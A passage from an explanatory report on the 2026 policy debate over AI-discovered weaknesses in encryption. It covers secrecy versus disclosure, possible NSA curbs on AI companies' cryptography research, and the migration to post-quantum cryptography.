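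This secrecy is easier to justify because defences take a long time to put in place. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so system owners have to replace the affected encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Publishing the attack methods before systems are updated could give attackers many months to use them. New encryption also won't protect messages that spies have already copied and may be able to read later.

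But secrecy makes it harder for others to prepare. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) objects that the government hasn't said which encryption is weak, and that people are panicking without solid information. Soghoian wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and wants NIST, rather than the National Security Agency (NSA), to speak for the government. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

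Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter, who said the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, reports that researchers might need security clearances and that the agency might see their findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly paused their work. Soghoian thinks stopping the research is unwise and won't work. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

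The Cryptography Incident Review Group wants AI companies to share more, including what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Cryptographers come to trust a method when many people have tried to break it and failed. If companies keep their failed attempts secret, outsiders can't tell whether a method has survived months of work by a powerful model or nobody has seriously used a model to attack it.
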